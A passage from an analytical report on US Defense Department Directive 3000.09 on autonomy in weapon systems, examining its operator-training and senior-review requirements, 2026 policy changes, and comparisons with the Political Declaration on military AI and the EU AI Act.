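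The Department of Defense first issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and replaced it in 2023 with a directive of the same name, the latest version known to be public. The 2023 directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is autonomous, even if a sailor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds, but not cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

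### Who owes the operator what

The directive divides the duties among several offices.

| Duty | Who must carry it out | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Establish training, doctrine and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | The armed services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies | All covered weapons |
| Certify that operators have had training in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs | The same bodies | All covered weapons |
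| Review the training, doctrine and TTPs periodically | The same bodies | All covered weapons |
| Verify a demonstration, before fielding, that the training, doctrine, TTPs and controls allow appropriate human judgment | Three senior officials | Only weapons that need senior review |
| Use the weapon consistently with its testing, operator training, doctrine and TTPs | Combatant commanders, who direct US operations in a region or field | All covered weapons |

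Suppose the Army buys an automatic gun to protect a base from small drones. The Army has to write a course and procedures for the gun and certify that the crews have completed the training. If the gun turns out to mistake large birds for drones, the Army should add this to the course, because the periodic review is meant to ensure that operators understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions. A commander who later wants to use the gun in a city has to consider whether the crews trained for using it there.

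If the directive had existed in 2003, the Army would have found it hard to justify leaving a known fault in Patriot's software out of crew training.

Certification is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as the signed qualifications on the McCain showed. Each service certifies that its own operators have received training, not that they can recognise a false target. A crew that only sat through a slide presentation could receive the same certification as one that rejected every false track in a simulator.

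### Operator error as a failure of the system

The directive defines a failure as a real or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. The possible causes it lists include human error and faulty human-machine interaction, as well as software errors, jamming and decoys. A service therefore cannot meet its duty to minimise failures just by showing that the equipment worked and the operator made the mistake. Under this definition, Admiral Crowe's finding that Aegis had performed as designed on the Vincennes would have covered only part of the system.

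The 2023 version also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This should reduce mode confusion. Because designers have to meet this requirement, the services cannot rely on training alone.

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some risk remains, because the only way to remove it completely would be never to fire. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It puts an under secretary in charge of overseeing minimum thresholds for the risk and reliability of autonomous functions, but mentions no such threshold for crews.

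The definition of an unintended engagement changed slightly between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target. The 2023 version covers the use of force against them whether or not it does damage, so it seems to include a missile that narrowly misses a friendly jet, like the second one the Gettysburg fired.

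### From "will ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against an adversary who adapts and complete engagements within the time the commander intends. In 2023 it changed "will ensure" to "will provide sufficient confidence" and added that engagements must also stay within the intended geographic area.

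The newer wording is more realistic, because no course or test can guarantee how a crew will behave in a war. Evaluators can also measure confidence. If a group of crews completes 299 independent, realistic trials without a wrongful engagement, an evaluator can be 95% confident that their true error rate is below 1% (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). After only 29 such trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 10%. The directive does not specify a required confidence level or a maximum error rate, so officials could accept either result.

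Michael Horowitz, who led the revision and co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. He was right about operator training, since the duties to certify operators and review their training periodically are almost the same in both versions. Neither version sets a numerical standard, so although "sufficient confidence" could be read as lowering the bar, it is hard to name a weapon that would have failed the old test and passed the new one.

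### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

At the second review, the officials must verify that adequate training is available and that operators and commanders use it. They must also verify that the combination of training, procedures and controls has been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review, so officials might have to re-examine the training after a software update that changes how the weapon chooses its targets.

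The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised defences that fire at materiel (equipment, not people) to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on bases or crewed ships and vehicles. A saturation attack uses more weapons than a crew could deal with one by one. Patriot's automatic mode fits this description when a battery defends a base against ballistic missiles. In 2023 the department extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

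These exemptions cover only the senior review. The services must still train and certify the crews of an exempt weapon, review that training, and test the weapon under realistic conditions.

There are good reasons to exempt such defences. Armed forces have used them for decades, their usual targets are incoming weapons, and a delay in fielding one could leave a base or ship unprotected. But their operators have the least time to notice that the machine is wrong. The exemption therefore means that senior officials need not see a demonstration for some of the jobs where poor training is most dangerous. Ordinary testing may still expose poor training, as it did with Patriot crews in 2006, but those evaluators could not make anyone fix it.

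In cases of urgent military need, the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver also does not cover the duties to train and certify operators, which are in another part of the directive.

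An urgent need also shortens the time available for training. A service could certify crews after a hurried course without anyone having to show that the course had worked. Congress has enacted a section on notification of waivers under the directive, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So there is no public example of what officials have accepted as a demonstration that training worked.

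### What the directive leaves open

The directive sets no minimum number of training hours, pass mark or interval for refresher training. It requires "periodic" review of the training without specifying how often. It also does not require a service to show that trained operators make fewer errors than untrained ones, or that they still perform well six months after the course.

Two services could comply with the same text very differently. One might give its operators two days of lessons and a written test, while the other might give them three months in a simulator, with false tracks and missing alarms, and retest them twice a year. Both could certify their operators, but the experiments described earlier suggest that the second group would make fewer errors.

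It is reasonable for the directive to be flexible about training, because it covers everything from a homing missile to the defences of a warship, and no single number of hours would suit them all. If it required 40 hours, a unit might also stop there whether or not its crews were ready. The US government made a similar argument about the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, saying that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. The first directive also lasted more than ten years, and any detailed training standard in it could have become obsolete in that time.

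Critics object that such broad terms are hard to enforce. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A contribution for the National Defense University's INSS calls the directive necessary but insufficient in scope and depth, given the progress of AI. The 2023 version requires tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it, but it leaves the methods to others. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly fair in reporting that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

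Another criticism concerns which systems count as weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and that doctrine, tactics and training should reflect this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

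Automation bias can lead an analyst who approves a computer's list of targets to make the same error as an operator at a missile console. But if the department classes the analyst's software as a planning aid rather than part of a weapon, the directive's training requirements do not apply to it.

Flexibility is a convincing reason not to set one standard for every weapon, but it does not explain why each weapon should not have its own. The directive could require the service that buys a weapon to state how many false targets its crews must reject in a test, how many real ones they must still engage, and how soon they must be retested. Drone and warship crews would have different standards, and an evaluator could check both.

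### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without publishing it or announcing the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

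This would change the operator's job in the way Bainbridge described, from doing a task to watching a machine do it. The doctrine acknowledges some of the danger. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same story, it warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. But the chapter is about the future and does not order anyone to field such a system. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

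Secrecy also makes the training harder to judge. Directive 3000.09 requires operators to learn the doctrine for their weapons, but the public can read only the 2018 edition of the targeting doctrine. Researchers outside the military therefore cannot compare what crews learn with what the current edition requires of them.

On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct.

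The memorandum also gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to develop and implement a curriculum on AI. Relevant staff are to learn how to use AI systems according to official guidance and to keep up with what the systems can and cannot do. The curriculum reaches more people than the directive because it is not limited to weapons. It may do less for each of them, because there is only weak evidence that general knowledge of AI reduces over-reliance, and a crew also needs to know how its own system fails.

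A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire. He did not mention operator training in any of his six questions, although poor training had contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

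Searches of news coverage up to 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no replacement directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Unless a new version is found, the 2023 directive is the version to use.

Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require systems to record how they select targets and to let operators supervise and stop them. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help investigators learn how often operators catch a machine's errors. A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential combat skills.

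These were committee proposals in the summer of 2026, and it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass them. The House version was less specific than the Senate's. The Senate draft would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office a large role, but the department's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut left the office with too few people to do the required testing, the legal requirement would achieve little.

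Hegseth also moved to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons, which will often qualify for the exemption from senior review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials should grant interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. He issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

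The memo sensibly states that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires training. But officials who deny approval must give a signed explanation, and ExecutiveGov's account includes no similar requirement for those who approve a system before its crews are ready. Officials therefore have more reason to worry about delay than about poor training.

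### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A 30 November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operational capability, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating a full combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

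The project's staff had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, the deadline most relevant to operators. A permanent career operating autonomous systems could keep people in the job long enough to become proficient, unlike the Patriot operators, whom the Army kept moving. This would work only if the services also kept them on similar equipment.

The new command could also make it unclear who must certify operators. Directive 3000.09 gives that duty to the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, while combatant commanders are responsible for using weapons in line with the operators' training. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the Senate committee proposed a similar command with responsibility for joint training and doctrine. A new directive would have to settle whether the command or the operators' own services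 must certify them, because otherwise each could assume that the other had done it.

### A voluntary declaration and a European law

Two other sets of rules cover training for people who supervise AI. The US government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes some systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical care.

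| | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | US weapons with autonomous functions | Military AI in general | High-risk civilian AI |
| Legal force | Binding within the Pentagon | Voluntary | Law, enforced with fines |
| Training | Services certify that operators have had it | States should train people who use military AI or approve its use | Organisations must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
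| Applies from | January 2023 for the current version | A state's endorsement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The declaration is broader than the directive because it also covers software that only advises commanders. Its stated purposes for training include reducing automation bias, a term the directive never uses. However, states that endorse the declaration face no penalty if they don't train anyone.

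The AI Act also mentions automation bias. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to suitable people. These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

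Like the directive, the Act sets no training hours or pass marks for these overseers and does not require proof that their training reduces errors. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two trained people have separately verified it. Separate verification could work better than the pairs in the experiments described earlier, but probably only if each person has to compare the images without knowing the other's decision.
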